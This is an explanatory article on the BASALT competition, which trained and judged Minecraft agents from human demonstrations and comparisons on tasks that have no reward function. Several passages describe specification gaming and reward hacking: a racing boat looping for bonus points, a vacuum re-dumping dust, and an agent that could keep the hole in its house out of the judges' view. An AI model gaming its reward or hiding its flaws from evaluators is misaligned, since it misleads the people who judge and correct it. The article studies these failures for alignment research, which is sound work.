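# The BASALT competition: training and judging Minecraft agents on tasks without a reward function

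## What the competition was and the terms it uses

BASALT (the Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) was an artificial intelligence research competition that ran in 2021 and 2022 as part of NeurIPS, one of the main yearly machine learning conferences. Entrants built agents (programs that act on their own) to carry out four tasks in the video game Minecraft. One task was to build a waterfall and then take a scenic picture of it.

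Part of this task looks easy for a program to score. The game keeps track of every block in its world, so a short piece of code could check that the player emptied a bucket of water and that the water fell some distance. Scoring the scenery is harder. A programmer could award points for the height of the fall, or for the share of the final image that shows water. But a thin trickle down a bare cliff would get top marks under the first rule, and so would a close-up of nothing but water under the second. Further rules would fix those cases but probably allow other poor images to score well.

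BASALT's organisers described each task in a paragraph of English instead of writing a reward function. After the entries were in, they showed people pairs of videos of different agents attempting the same task and asked which agent had done it better. The other three tasks were to find a cave, to pen a pair of farm animals next to a village house, and to build a new house that matches its neighbours without harming the village.

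### Organisers, money and dates

Rohin Shah led the first edition. He had earned his doctorate at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a UC Berkeley research group led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and had since joined DeepMind. The competition proposal, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021), traces the idea to his frustration at the lack of good benchmarks for algorithms that learn what people prefer. Seven of the thirteen organisers were CHAI members, according to CHAI's *NeurIPS MineRL BASALT Competition Launches* (2021). The others came from Carnegie Mellon University, OpenAI, the University of Eastern Finland and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning contests and collected the entries through its website.

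The competition's money came from technology companies and philanthropy. For the first edition, *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges Open Philanthropy (a grant-making organisation), Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and AI Journal. For the second, *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) lists the FTX Future Fund (a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX), Microsoft, Encultured AI and AI Journal. OpenAI also paid for that year's recordings of human players, according to *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023).

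The 2021 prizes totalled $12,000, and the organisers gave $500 computing grants to 26 participants who lacked the hardware to compete. In AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022*, they announced $20,000 in ordinary prizes for 2022 and a further $100,000 for any entry that reached human level on at least three of the four tasks. They defined human level as judges preferring the agent's attempts to human demonstrations at least half the time, and no agent reached it.

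The main dates are these:

- July 2021: the organisers publish their proposal and open the contest on the 7th, with entries due by 15 October.
- December 2021: the winning teams present their agents at NeurIPS on the 9th, according to the schedule on AIcrowd. Over the whole edition 37 teams have made 271 submissions.
- 2022: the second edition runs for four months with the same four tasks, and 63 teams make 504 submissions. Entrants can now start from a network that OpenAI has already trained to play Minecraft. The human judging lasts from November into January 2023.
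- December 2023: the organisers publish BEDD, the BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset, which contains the 2022 recordings of human players and the judges' answers.

The original plan was a yearly contest whose tasks would grow harder as the agents improved. Shah and his co-organisers imagined agents that could eventually follow arbitrary plain-language instructions on public Minecraft servers, or work out what a group of players was building and help. The contest seems to have stopped well short of that, after two editions with identical tasks. In the BEDD paper, Milani and colleagues refer to two completed years of competition and offer the data as a benchmark that researchers can use without waiting for another contest.

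### What an agent sees and does in Minecraft

Minecraft, fully released in 2011, takes place in a world of cubic blocks of earth, stone, wood, water and other materials. Players dig up blocks, place them elsewhere and combine materials into tools, which is called crafting. The game generates a new landscape for each world, with plains, mountains, caves and villages. Players can choose their own goals, so some farm, some explore, and some spend months building a cathedral.

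BASALT used MineRL, a software package that connects agents to Minecraft. MineRL sends the agent an image of the world from the player's point of view, the agent responds with an action, the game advances by a twentieth of a second, and MineRL sends the next image. In the 2022 edition, an attempt at the waterfall task could last up to five minutes, so an agent might have to choose 6,000 actions.

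The agents' controls and observations changed between the two editions. In 2021 agents had simplified controls, in which crafting an item took a single command, and for most tasks they also received information beyond the image, such as what the player was carrying. The 2022 setup was closer to a human player's. Agents received only the screen image and used a virtual keyboard and mouse, so to craft an item they had to move the pointer through the crafting menu.

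Minecraft has no camera, so the organisers treated the agent's view when it ended its attempt as the scenic picture. Agents ended an attempt by throwing a snowball in 2021 and by pressing the Escape key in 2022. In both years the rules barred entrants from extracting hidden information from the game, such as the distance to the nearest tree, because such information is not directly available in the physical world.

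### Rewards, demonstrations and reward models

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it observes. The policy is usually a neural network, which contains many numbers that training gradually adjusts. A decent policy for the waterfall task would empty the bucket when the image shows the edge of a high ledge and keep climbing when it shows a slope.

A reward function is a program that gives the agent a number for what it does. For woodcutting, it could give one point for each log the player collects. Reinforcement learning uses these numbers to train the agent. The agent acts more or less at random at first, the reward function scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high totals more likely. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N, where r₁, r₂, … are the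 rewards at successive steps of an N-step attempt (many methods count later rewards for somewhat less).

Woodcutting suits a reward function well. The organisers call making a waterfall a "fuzzy task", meaning that people can describe it and judge the result but would struggle to write a correct reward function for it.

One way around the problem is to show the agent what to do. A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task, stored as a sequence of screen images and actions. A waterfall demonstration, for instance, records the player climbing a hill, pouring the water, walking off and turning around to look, with twenty image-action pairs per second. Imitation learning trains a policy from demonstrations instead of rewards. An agent that imitates people looking for caves can learn where they tend to look without anyone having to define a cave.

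Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. It trains a network to predict, from each image in the recordings, what the player did next. Training raises the probability the network assigns to the action the player took. To play, the agent carries out the actions the network predicts.

The organisers gave entrants a simple agent of this kind as a baseline to start from, and its attempts at the waterfall show how the method can fail. The baseline had learned to go near waterfalls, but it did not usually make one. Shah and colleagues suspected that the mix of data was the cause, since pouring water accounts for a tiny fraction of the actions in the recordings. In the 2022 demonstrations, people spent an average of 84 seconds on the waterfall task, or nearly 1,700 images, and emptying a bucket takes one click. A network that never predicted the click would still be right about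 almost everything else. The 2021 baseline also had no memory. AIcrowd pointed out to entrants that an agent without memory can hardly tell whether it built the waterfall in front of it or found it there.

Judgements about the agent's own behaviour are another source of information, and this is where reward models come in. A reward model is a network trained on human judgements to predict which behaviour people prefer, and it does the job of the missing reward function. Suppose a person watches two clips and prefers clip A, in which the agent has stepped back until the whole waterfall is in view, to clip B, in which it is staring at a rock. The reward model gives each clip a score, R(A) and R(B), and a standard formula links the scores to the choice:

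P(A preferred to B) = exp(βR(A)) / (exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B)))

β expresses how reliably the person picks the clip with the higher score. With β at 1, the person is equally likely to pick either clip when the scores are equal, and should pick clip A about 88 per cent of the time when it leads by two points. Training adjusts the scores until the formula gives high probability to the choices people made. Reinforcement learning can then use the scores in place of a programmed reward function. The proposal also suggested using the formula for practice on Minecraft tasks that do have a reward function. An entrant could use the known rewards to simulate a person's choices, and so test a method without hiring anyone.

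The organisers call all these techniques learning from human feedback. They use "feedback" to mean any information about what the designer wants, including demonstrations, comparisons between clips, labels on images, and corrections such as "this would have been a good spot for the waterfall". The phrase is now more familiar from chatbots, where it usually means training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning. BASALT's broader sense also includes behavioural cloning. The organisers hoped to encourage such methods but did not require them, and entrants could write parts of an agent by hand as ordinary code.

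### The sister contest with a programmed reward

BASALT is easy to confuse with MineRL Diamond, an older contest that ran alongside it in 2021 on the same software and with several of the same organisers. Diamond agents had to obtain a diamond, which means working through a chain of materials and tools, from wood to stone to iron. A reward function for this is not hard to write. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) describes one that gives 1 point for the first log, 2 for planks, and so on up to 256 for an iron pickaxe and 1,024 for the diamond. The contest tested how little experience an agent needs. *The MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (Guss, Codel and Hofmann, 2019) had proposed it to find algorithms that use human demonstrations to cut the amount of practice drastically. Training in the main research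 track of 2021 was therefore limited to eight million steps in the game, about 111 hours of play, and four days on a single graphics processor. That track also prohibited hand-written behaviour, whereas BASALT capped computing time and hours of live human feedback but allowed nearly any method. Demonstrations in BASALT were meant to replace the reward, not to help an agent reach a known reward sooner as they did in Diamond.

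Diamond received 1,190 submissions in 2021, compared with BASALT's 271. Shah and colleagues were not sure why. They blamed a clumsy submission system, among other things, but also suspected that the lack of a reward function put people off, because entrants had no quick way to tell whether a change to their agent had helped.

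## The argument for testing on tasks without a reward function

Because BASALT had no reward function, its organisers had to pay people to judge the agents, which a short program did in Diamond. They accepted the cost because they distrusted the usual way of testing agents that learn from people. Researchers would take a game with a programmed reward, hide the reward from the agent, train it on demonstrations or comparisons, and then use the reward to measure how well it had learned. The organisers thought this made the methods look better than they were.

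Shah set out two conditions for a more realistic test in his weekly research digest, the *Alignment Newsletter*. It should be hard to write a reward function for the task, and the agent's world should offer many other goals that the agent could have pursued.

### A written reward as evidence

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function defines good behaviour in every situation the agent may meet, including those the function's designer never imagined. Shah and colleagues give the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for picking up bonus items. An agent trained to maximise points learned to go round in a loop forever, collecting the items, and got a very high score without finishing the race.

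In specification gaming, an agent earns a high reward without doing what the designer meant. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dust, so it dumps the dust out to collect it again. A reward function for BASALT's tasks would be open to the same problem. When Milani and colleagues analysed the human recordings, they used right mouse clicks as a rough count of blocks placed and movement keys as a rough measure of distance. An agent could score well on both by walking into a wall and clicking, and they warned researchers not to train agents on these numbers.

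A designer who watched the boat for a minute would see the problem and could change the points. Mistakes that don't show up in testing are harder to deal with. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward function works on every type of ground she tries. But when the robot reaches lava, for which the function has no sensible value, it drives through it.

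Their proposal is that the robot should treat the reward Alice wrote as an observation about what she wants. They assume that she is more likely to write a given reward if it leads to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(βV)

V is the true reward the robot can expect in Alice's test environment if it maximises the written one, and β represents how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, based on the one she wrote. There was no lava in the tests, so a true reward that punishes lava fits the evidence as well as one that ignores it, and the robot has to allow for both. In a small simulated grid world, a robot that took the written reward literally crossed the lava, while one that used the inference and planned cautiously went around it.

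BASALT's organisers took from this the idea that a reward function is one flawed source of information among several, and that designers need other ways to tell an agent what they want. An agent could learn from a flawed reward and human judgements together, so this idea doesn't by itself require a contest without a reward. The case for removing the reward depends more on problems with the existing tests.

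### Games that give the goal away

In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. VentureBeat's *BASALT Minecraft competition aims to advance reinforcement learning* points out that a player who doesn't hit the ball back loses, so an agent that does well on this test may have learned nothing more than "Don't die".

In 2018, Burda and colleagues trained Atari agents on curiosity alone. The agents were rewarded for reaching situations they had failed to predict and never saw the game's score, yet they still tended to score well. Milani and colleagues explain that in some Atari games, playing in any way other than the intended one kills the player and sends it back to the start. An agent rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations therefore has to stay alive and make progress, which also earns points.

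The other example in the proposal is Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that is supposed to hop forward. Kostrikov and colleagues used it in 2018 to study GAIL, an imitation method that trains a second network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's. The agent earns reward for behaviour that this network classifies as the demonstrator's. A common formula for the reward is −log(1 − D), where D is the network's estimate of the probability that a step came from the demonstrator. Kostrikov and colleagues set the network's output to a constant equivalent to D = ½, so the reward was −log ½ = log 2, or about 0.69, whatever the robot did.

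This reward contains no information about hopping. But an attempt ends when the robot falls over, so the robot could collect more reward by staying upright. It learned to stand still, which earned about 1,000 points on Hopper's official reward, around a third of an expert's score, because the official reward includes a point for every step the robot stays up and an attempt lasts at most 1,000 steps.

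The Hopper result casts more doubt on low scores than on high ones. If an expert gets about 3,000 points, a method that reaches 2,900 has clearly learned to hop. Researchers could fix the problem by comparing every method with the robot that stands still. The problem is harder to fix in Atari, at least for the games in which curiosity alone leads to a high score.

A reader of Shah's newsletter suggested modifying the old games instead. For example, two Pong players could both try to lose, or a player could be required to break some bricks and spare others. These changes would remove the link between surviving and succeeding, but a program would still compute the score, which the organisers objected to for a separate reason.

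### Tuning on a score that real projects lack

Any training method has settings to choose, such as the size of the network or the length of training. Suppose a team wants to teach Hopper to hop from human comparisons. It can train an agent with each of thirty combinations of settings, look up each agent's hidden reward, and publish the best. Although the agents trained without the reward, the team used it to make a choice that the human comparisons alone might not have supported. A company that wants a robot to tidy kitchens can't choose settings this way because it has no reward to look up.

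Shah suspected that this led researchers to overestimate their methods. He compared it to work on language models, where people had overestimated how well a model learns from a few examples because they had used large sets of examples to choose the prompt's wording.

When the reward is known, researchers can also easily produce artificial demonstrations by training an agent on that reward and recording it. Shah reported evidence that these are a poor substitute for human demonstrations, since the best loss function (the quantity that training minimises) differed between the two. People sometimes stop to think, for instance, so the same scene in their recordings may be followed by an action or by no action. BASALT mostly avoids this problem because nobody had an agent that could do the tasks well enough to provide demonstrations.

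The lack of a reward function slowed development, which may have kept entrants away in 2021. In 2022 the organisers added an introductory task, obtaining a diamond shovel, that had a programmed reward. *B-Pref*, by Lee, Smith and colleagues, responds to the same shortage of benchmarks but treats fast evaluation of new algorithms as a key requirement. Two of its co-authors, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, also helped to organise BASALT. BASALT used human evaluation, which its organisers expected to cost them about $100 per submission.

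BASALT may also not fully prevent the tuning. In the discussion under *BASALT*, the announcement on the web forum LessWrong, Shah conceded that a dishonest entrant could tune an agent with the game's internal data and then submit only the final settings. The organisers' inspection of the code might miss this, though he thought it would take too much effort to be worthwhile. Milani and colleagues later published looser rules for research use, under which the agent may see only the screen image but researchers may read other information from the game while they develop it. This seems to allow some of the tuning that the contest was meant to exclude.

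### Why an open world might help

Minecraft players set their own goals, so the game doesn't count a waterfall as a success or end when the player fails to make one. If an agent makes a waterfall and then turns to look at it, the idea almost certainly came from people. In BASALT, an agent needs human feedback or data even to learn what the task is, which Milani and colleagues regard as the main difference from most earlier benchmarks.

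The tasks do contain some hints. An agent starts the waterfall task on a mountain with a bucket of water, and the animal task with fences, gates and food that attracts animals. A curious agent would probably empty the bucket somewhere eventually, but it would have much less reason to choose a good spot, walk away and end the attempt with the waterfall in view. Running a curiosity-only agent on the four tasks and showing the videos to judges would test this directly, but the organisers do not appear to have done so.

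### What the organisers hoped to gain

Shah and colleagues claimed that better methods of learning from human feedback would have three benefits, the most immediate being that people could use AI for fuzzy tasks. The famous successes of reinforcement learning, in Go and in the video games Dota and StarCraft, all came in games with a clear programmed reward. The quality of an article summary is much harder to formalise because it depends on which details matter in context. But in 2020, Stiennon and colleagues got strong results by training a model to imitate human summaries and then to learn from people's comparisons of summaries.

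The proposal also gives the example of a user who asks an AI assistant to buy a diamond necklace, not realising that it would leave her unable to pay her rent. A human assistant would point this out before buying it. Nobody can list in advance every instruction that an assistant should question, but an AI assistant could learn from people when to question one.

The organisers next claim that legislators can't simply require AI to be "fair" or "safe", because nobody knows how to define these words precisely enough to build a system around them. They suggest that a law could instead require developers to train their systems to match the idea of fairness that a "reasonable person" would accept, a standard courts already use. Their example is the recommender systems that choose what people see online. Critics say these systems harm their users, though the organisers note that this is disputed.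 If the critics are right, legislators could demand systems that promote whatever people predict would improve the user's well-being.

Legislators would then not need to write a mathematical definition, but they would still have to decide whose predictions count. The organisers acknowledge in a footnote that the methods can match the predictions of a particular person, and that reasonable people may disagree. The proposal therefore addresses how to get a standard into a machine and leaves open how to choose it.

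The most ambitious claim is about value alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue people's goals. Stuart Russell and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have argued that a sufficiently powerful agent with a wrongly specified objective could cause an existential catastrophe. An agent that keeps learning its objective from people might avoid this. On LessWrong, Shah said that better methods would help but not solve the problem.

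One commenter there doubted that BASALT had much bearing on it. The commenter thought that specifying a reward for one task was a very different problem from specifying one for a general AI, and that even a reward that is right 99.9 per cent of the time leaves cases for a capable agent to exploit. Shah still held that single tasks are hard to specify too. He said that if he thought people could build a separate narrow system for every task, and that only general systems were dangerous, he would campaign for them to build only narrow systems.

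Minecraft results are most relevant to the claim about fuzzy tasks. If an agent builds a good house after watching people, that is some evidence that the methods work on tasks for which nobody can write a reward function. It is much weaker evidence about what an agent far more capable than its judges would do.

### Are the tasks really hard to specify?

The rules let entrants write their own reward functions and heuristics (hand-written rules of thumb), which caused most of the disagreement in the comments on *BASALT*. One commenter could imagine making the waterfall without machine learning, though with a massive amount of work. Hand-written solutions might win the contest but prove useless for harder tasks, such as following arbitrary instructions. The commenter would have preferred a contest where the designers didn't know the task in advance.

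Shah replied that designers of real systems do know the task in advance, and that he didn't want to ban anything they could do in practice. He argued that if people in AI safety believe their claim that reward functions are hard to specify, they should be able to find tasks where entrants are allowed to write a reward function but can't. He was less sure about heuristics, because the four tasks might turn out to be simple enough for them. He described the organisers as "sticking our necks out" in predicting that heuristics wouldn't work unless an entrant put in more effort than learning from demonstrations would take. They had already dropped a couple of candidate tasks that looked too easy to solve by hand.

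The prediction was partly right. The winning agents in both years contained hand-written parts, but they also relied on networks that had learned from human recordings and labels, and none performed nearly as well as human players.

Whether a program could score the tasks depends heavily on what data it is allowed to use. Minecraft stores the position of every block, so for the cave task a program with this data could check that the player is underground, that there is natural stone overhead and that the player didn't dig the way in. Its rules for overhangs and open ravines would be somewhat arbitrary, but its scores would probably match people's judgments most of the time, and later researchers have scored these tasks as pass or fail.

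The rules barred that data, and the job is much harder from the screen image alone. Shah and colleagues report that one team in 2021 used about 82,000 images labelled by people to train a network to recognise caves and eleven other kinds of scene. This supports the organisers in one sense, because labels are a form of human feedback, but it suggests that the difficulty with caves lies mostly in recognising them visually rather than in defining them. A self-driving car also needs many labelled images to recognise a stop sign, even though "stop sign" is not a fuzzy concept.

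A newsletter reader made the related point that a program could score parts of a task, such as finding water, even if it couldn't judge beauty. Shah agreed. He added that the organisers could have designed tasks to be scored automatically from the internal data, since entrants had no access to it, but they hadn't thought of any they liked as much. He avoided automatic scoring in general because anyone with a program that evaluates agents can also use it as a reward function.

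Other parts of the tasks would stay difficult even with full access to the game. A program could easily count the animals in a pen and check for a gate. Checking that the player did not harm the village is harder, because the organisers gave examples of harm, such as attacking villagers or taking animals from existing pens, but no complete list. The house is probably the hardest to score. It had to match the style of the village, but the organisers said they were more interested in slight deviations than in an exact copy, and a program that measured similarity to the neighbouring houses would score an exact copy highest. The organisers' claim is therefore convincing for the house and the scenic picture, but rather weak for the cave.

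### How lifelike Minecraft is

The organisers barred internal data to match conditions in the physical world, where engineers usually have no perfect simulator. This is a fair reason, but the ban also rules out the kinds of data that engineers can collect. A warehouse operator can put a scale under a shelf or a tag on a box, and a farmer can fit a gate with a sensor.

VentureBeat reports the organisers' view that Minecraft is easy to understand because its tools work much like real ones and its players have familiar aims, such as building a shelter and finding enough food. The likeness is loose. An agent can learn to build in Minecraft without learning to use mortar. One bucket of water is enough for a large waterfall, and two give the player an endless supply.

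The organisers' argument, however, depends on the designer being in a similar position in both settings, not on Minecraft resembling building work. The designer can show what a good result looks like and recognise one, but can't write it down as a formula. Minecraft reproduces this position quite well, and because the game is so popular, researchers can easily hire people who know it well enough to teach and judge agents. It reproduces the consequences of mistakes less well, because an agent that wrecks a Minecraft village does its designer no harm, and the next attempt starts with the village intact.

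### The judges and the designer

Human judges, like a programmed score, may favour something the designer doesn't want. Shah and colleagues acknowledged that judges might overlook factors the organisers cared about, or give weight to features that weren't very important. They didn't consider this a major problem for the contest, because entrants were meant to build agents that the judges would prefer, whatever the organisers thought, and a public leaderboard was supposed to help entrants learn what judges liked. They said that in real applications it would also be important to check that the judgements correlated with real-world value.

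This is a reasonable rule for a contest, since all entrants face the same judges, but it fits less well with the organisers' larger aim of building systems that do what their designers intend. Judges saw a video from the agent's point of view, so they could easily miss damage that never appeared on the screen. The organisers seem to have been aware of this in the house task, where they told agents to finish by turning slowly so that all the walls and the roof were visible. An agent trained to please the judges might learn to show its good wall and keep the hole in the back out of view, much as the boat learned to skip the finish line.

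*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes a designer whose true reward is too complex to write down exactly, so the agent has to maximise an approximation, called a proxy. One of its examples is a reward function inferred from someone's choices between pairs of recordings. On this account, a reward model trained on BASALT's comparisons is still a proxy, though it may be a better one than points for bonus items.

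The same concern applies to automatic judges. In 2023 Milani and colleagues, including Shah, suggested training programs on human judges' recorded answers to give researchers quick feedback. By Shah's earlier reasoning, any such program could also serve as a reward function, and agents trained on it might learn to exploit its errors. Milani and colleagues meant the programs to complement human judges, and their rules still require people to do the final evaluation.

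## The four tasks, the demonstrations and the rules

The organisers gave entrants and judges the same short description of each task. Milani and colleagues reprint the 2022 versions in their retrospective on that year's contest.

### What the agents had to do

FindCave starts on a grassy plain. The agent carries nothing and has three minutes to find a natural cave, enter it and end the attempt. It may not dig down from the surface. The organisers meant this to be the easiest task, and its success is the closest of the four to a yes-or-no judgement. The agent still has to decide when it is inside. A judge may not count an attempt that ends at the mouth of the cave, but the agent may come to harm if it keeps exploring. One human player fell into a ravine and died within five seconds of starting.

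In MakeWaterfall, the agent starts in steep mountains. MineRL's documentation lists its equipment in 2022 as a bucket of water, 20 blocks of cobblestone, a stone pickaxe and a stone shovel. In 2021 it had two buckets, according to AIcrowd's *MakeWaterfall*. The agent has five minutes to build a "beautiful waterfall", move to a good viewpoint and end the attempt with the waterfall in view. If it empties a bucket in a bad place, it can scoop the water up and try again. This is the only task in which the organisers forbade nothing.

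Shah and colleagues proposed judging the waterfall task by whether the agent made a waterfall and how pleasing its picture is. A programmer writing a reward function would have to decide how to weigh these criteria against each other, and how a tall, dull waterfall compares with a small one in a lovely valley.

In CreateVillageAnimalPen, the agent must build a pen like those Minecraft players use to breed animals for a steady supply of food. It starts in or near a village with 64 fences, 64 gates, a carrot, some wheat and some seeds. It has five minutes to fence off a pen next to one of the houses, lead in at least two animals of the same kind, and leave a gate that players can easily use. Animals follow a player who holds the right food, such as seeds for chickens. The pen may contain only one kind of animal, so the agent may kill a pig that wanders in with the cows.

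The agent must not harm the village, and it can't take animals from existing pens, which would be the quickest way to get two cows. The organisers also told entrants that the agent might need to reshape the ground to fit a pen in. A program therefore couldn't detect damage just by counting missing blocks, because the agent may dig a block of earth out of a slope but not out of a farm.

The 2021 task always took place in a plains village, according to AIcrowd's *CreateVillageAnimalPen*. The 2022 software could start a player in a snowy region with no animals, so the organisers promised to choose test worlds with suitable animals nearby.

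BuildVillageHouse has the longest limit, 12 minutes, although the organisers wanted the building work to take less than ten. The village may be in a desert, a savannah or some other region, and the style of its houses depends on the region. MineRL lists the agent's supplies as a stone axe, a stone pickaxe and 64 each of 28 materials, from oak logs and sandstone to packed ice, cobwebs and yellow dye. Most of these materials are wrong for any given village, so the agent has to look at the neighbouring houses and pick out the ones that match. It also has to turn logs into planks and build in a sensible place, such as beside the path, without harming the village. It then turns slowly to show the walls and roof, which was also part of the task in 2021, according to AIcrowd's *BuildVillageHouse*.

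The judges had to decide whether the result looked like a house and whether it belonged in the village. A program could check the materials, since each type of village uses a known set, but a shapeless heap of sandstone would pass that check in a desert village.

### Controls and the end of an attempt

MineRL's *General Information* lists the simplified 2021 controls for the related Diamond tasks. An agent could place a block of cobblestone or craft planks with a single action, and it saw the world in images of 64 by 64 pixels.

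BASALT's agents also saw the game at very low resolution that year, according to AIcrowd. The judges needed sharper videos, so the organisers ran the game at normal resolution and shrank each image before passing it to the agent. The shrunken images looked the same to a person as images from a low-resolution game, but their pixels differed slightly, and a neural network trained on one kind might do worse on the other. The organisers guessed that the difference in pixels would hardly matter, but entrants could avoid the risk by training on shrunken images, which could take two to three times as long.

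In 2022 agents used keyboard and mouse controls, which gave them many more chances to go wrong, especially in the house task, where making planks now took a series of pointer movements and clicks. The advantage was that people and agents now used the same actions, whereas in 2021 the organisers had to convert the players' menu clicks into single commands before entrants could train on the recordings. The new controls also suited VPT, OpenAI's pretrained Minecraft model, which had learned to play with a keyboard and mouse.

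To end an attempt, an agent now only had to press Escape instead of taking out a snowball and throwing it. The appendix to the BEDD paper still describes the snowball and two buckets of water, but these are from the 2021 version.

Pressing Escape ends an agent's attempt, but Minecraft players also use the key to close the inventory. An agent that copied this habit could end its attempt with a house half built.

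### The demonstrations

According to AIcrowd, entrants in 2021 had only 40 to 80 demonstrations to imitate for each task, some of them longer than the agent's time limit. The 2022 collection was far larger. Twenty contractors, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, recorded most of it between April and July 2022 for $20 an hour, and three of the organisers added some recordings. The contractors had already recorded Minecraft gameplay for other datasets. They worked from almost the same task descriptions as the entrants, with an example video for each task.

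In the BEDD paper, Milani and colleagues report 13,928 videos with 361 hours of play, or 26 million image-action pairs. The collection takes up 651 gigabytes.

| Task | Videos | Hours | Average attempt | Time limit | Attempts the player ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 5,466 | 91 | 60 seconds | 3 minutes | 93% |
| MakeWaterfall | 4,230 | 97 | 84 seconds | 5 minutes | 98% |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 2,833 | 89 | 119 seconds | 5 minutes | 95% |
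| BuildVillageHouse | 1,399 | 85 | 391 seconds | 12 minutes | 92% |

Milani and colleagues use the length of an attempt as a rough measure of difficulty, which makes the cave task the easiest and the house task the hardest. But more players failed to end the cave task than the waterfall task. Luck probably plays a part, since a cave may be a long way off, though one player found one and finished in under three seconds.

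The last column is also the paper's success rate, which counts an attempt as successful if the player ended it rather than dying or running out of time. The organisers distrusted programmed scores of this kind for agents, and this one has similar flaws. One cave attempt counts as a success even though the player ended it within two seconds, probably by a misclick. Another 67 recordings, apparently all by one player, count as failures because the player found a cave but went to look for more instead of ending the attempt.

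Milani and colleagues describe several other faults. One cave video lasts more than three minutes but has recorded actions for only 20 seconds. In another, the player ignores the task and makes stone tools. Several players finished their waterfall and then stared at it until time ran out. The researchers found these cases by sorting the data and looking at the extremes, and estimated that such oddities make up less than 1 per cent of the data, though they hadn't checked all of it. Rare faults can still affect behavioural cloning. Three minutes of staring adds 3,600 images of a player doing nothing, more than two average waterfall demonstrations combined.

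The recording software also cut the videos into five-minute pieces, so the 1,399 house videos contain only 778 attempts. The file names did not always show which pieces belonged together, and a few attempts had lost their first five minutes. As a rule of thumb, Milani and colleagues treated two files as one attempt if the first lasted exactly five minutes, the player had not pressed Escape outside a menu, and the file names contained the same identifier. Their spot checks suggested that this rule was wrong less than 1 per cent of the time.

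In the 2022 retrospective, which has many of the same authors, Milani and colleagues report a much higher total of over 600 hours of demonstrations. The reason for the difference is unclear, but the lower figure fits the other numbers better. At twenty images a second, 361 hours comes to 26 million images, while 600 hours would come to 43 million. The organisers had also set aside $10,000 for the contractors, which pays for 500 hours at their rate.

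### Why the baseline seldom made a waterfall

The 2021 baseline was a behavioural-cloning agent with a separate network for each task. It walked to waterfalls but seldom made one. The organisers simplified the actions only by turning smooth camera movements into fixed steps up, down, left or right.

Training can fail to teach a network when to make the click that creates the waterfall, because this failure adds little to the training loss. The loss is the average of −log p over all the images, where p is the probability that the network gives to the action the player took. An average 2022 demonstration has 1,680 images, and the player clicks to empty the bucket at one of them. Suppose a network cannot predict when to pour and gives the click a probability of 1/1,680 at every image. This adds log 1,680, or about 7.4 with natural logarithms, to the sum of −log p at the moment of the click,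 and about 1 over all the other images together. The average loss therefore rises by only about 0.005 per image.

If the network gets slightly better at predicting ordinary movement, so that it gives the correct action a probability of 91 per cent instead of 90, the loss falls by about 0.011 per image. This is more than twice the reduction from learning to pour, although a person can see that the agent fails the task without that one click. Even all the right clicks together, roughly 20 to 40 per waterfall attempt in 2022, make up only around 2 per cent of the images.

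Such an agent never pours if it always takes the most probable action. If it instead samples actions according to their probabilities, it will probably pour at some point, as long as it is holding the bucket, but the location will be random.

The same imbalance may explain why the agent went to waterfalls. A player pours the water once, then spends some time moving around with the waterfall in view, so the recordings contain many more examples of moving around than of pouring. Shah and colleagues presumed that the agent approached waterfalls to take pictures of them.

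Their explanation was a guess, and they do not appear to have tested it. One test would be to give rare actions more weight in training, as the third-placed team did in 2022. As another remedy, AIcrowd suggested that entrants could have people watch the agent's attempts and mark when it should have poured. In the 2021 results that Shah and colleagues published, four of the ten ranked teams scored lower than the baseline on the waterfall task, some of them only slightly.

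### The rules

The proposal makes the contest "no-holds-barred" because engineers who build a real system may use any method that works. For 2022, AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022* explicitly permits hand-written rules for moving the player. The open rules also saved the organisers some work. Shah and colleagues received hardly any questions about them in 2021, whereas the organisers of Diamond had to keep explaining which methods were allowed.

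The organisers still hoped for general methods, so they counted all four tasks towards the final score. An entrant who relied on hand-written solutions would have to write four of them. The winning entries had hand-written parts, which suggests that this incentive was rather weak.

The main prohibition was on extracting hidden data from the game, and it applied during training as well as to the finished agent. For example, an entrant could not use game data to detect when the agent was in a village and reward it for going there, even if the finished agent worked from images alone. Without this rule, entrants could have used hidden data to write the kind of reward function the organisers wanted them to do without.

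Rules about training are hard to enforce if the organisers see only the trained agent, so teams also had to submit their training code. The organisers inspected and reran the code of teams in contention for prizes. The code had to train all four agents within four days on a fixed machine, which in 2022 had 12 processor cores and one Nvidia K80, a graphics processor from 2014. During those four days, it could use up to ten hours of live human feedback in total. Teams chose how to divide the training time and feedback hours among the tasks.

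Shah and colleagues gave three reasons for such limits. They had to be able to afford the retraining, they didn't want the contest to go to whoever had the largest network and the most feedback, and they wanted to encourage methods that use feedback efficiently. Their first draft allowed more feedback, about five hours for each task.

The prizes depended on the agent each team submitted, and the retrained agent served only as a check. If the retrained agent was much worse, the team might have trained the original with extra computing power or forbidden data and then submitted different code. The organisers could disqualify a team for this, but they disqualified nobody in 2021, when the retrained agents behaved much like the originals.

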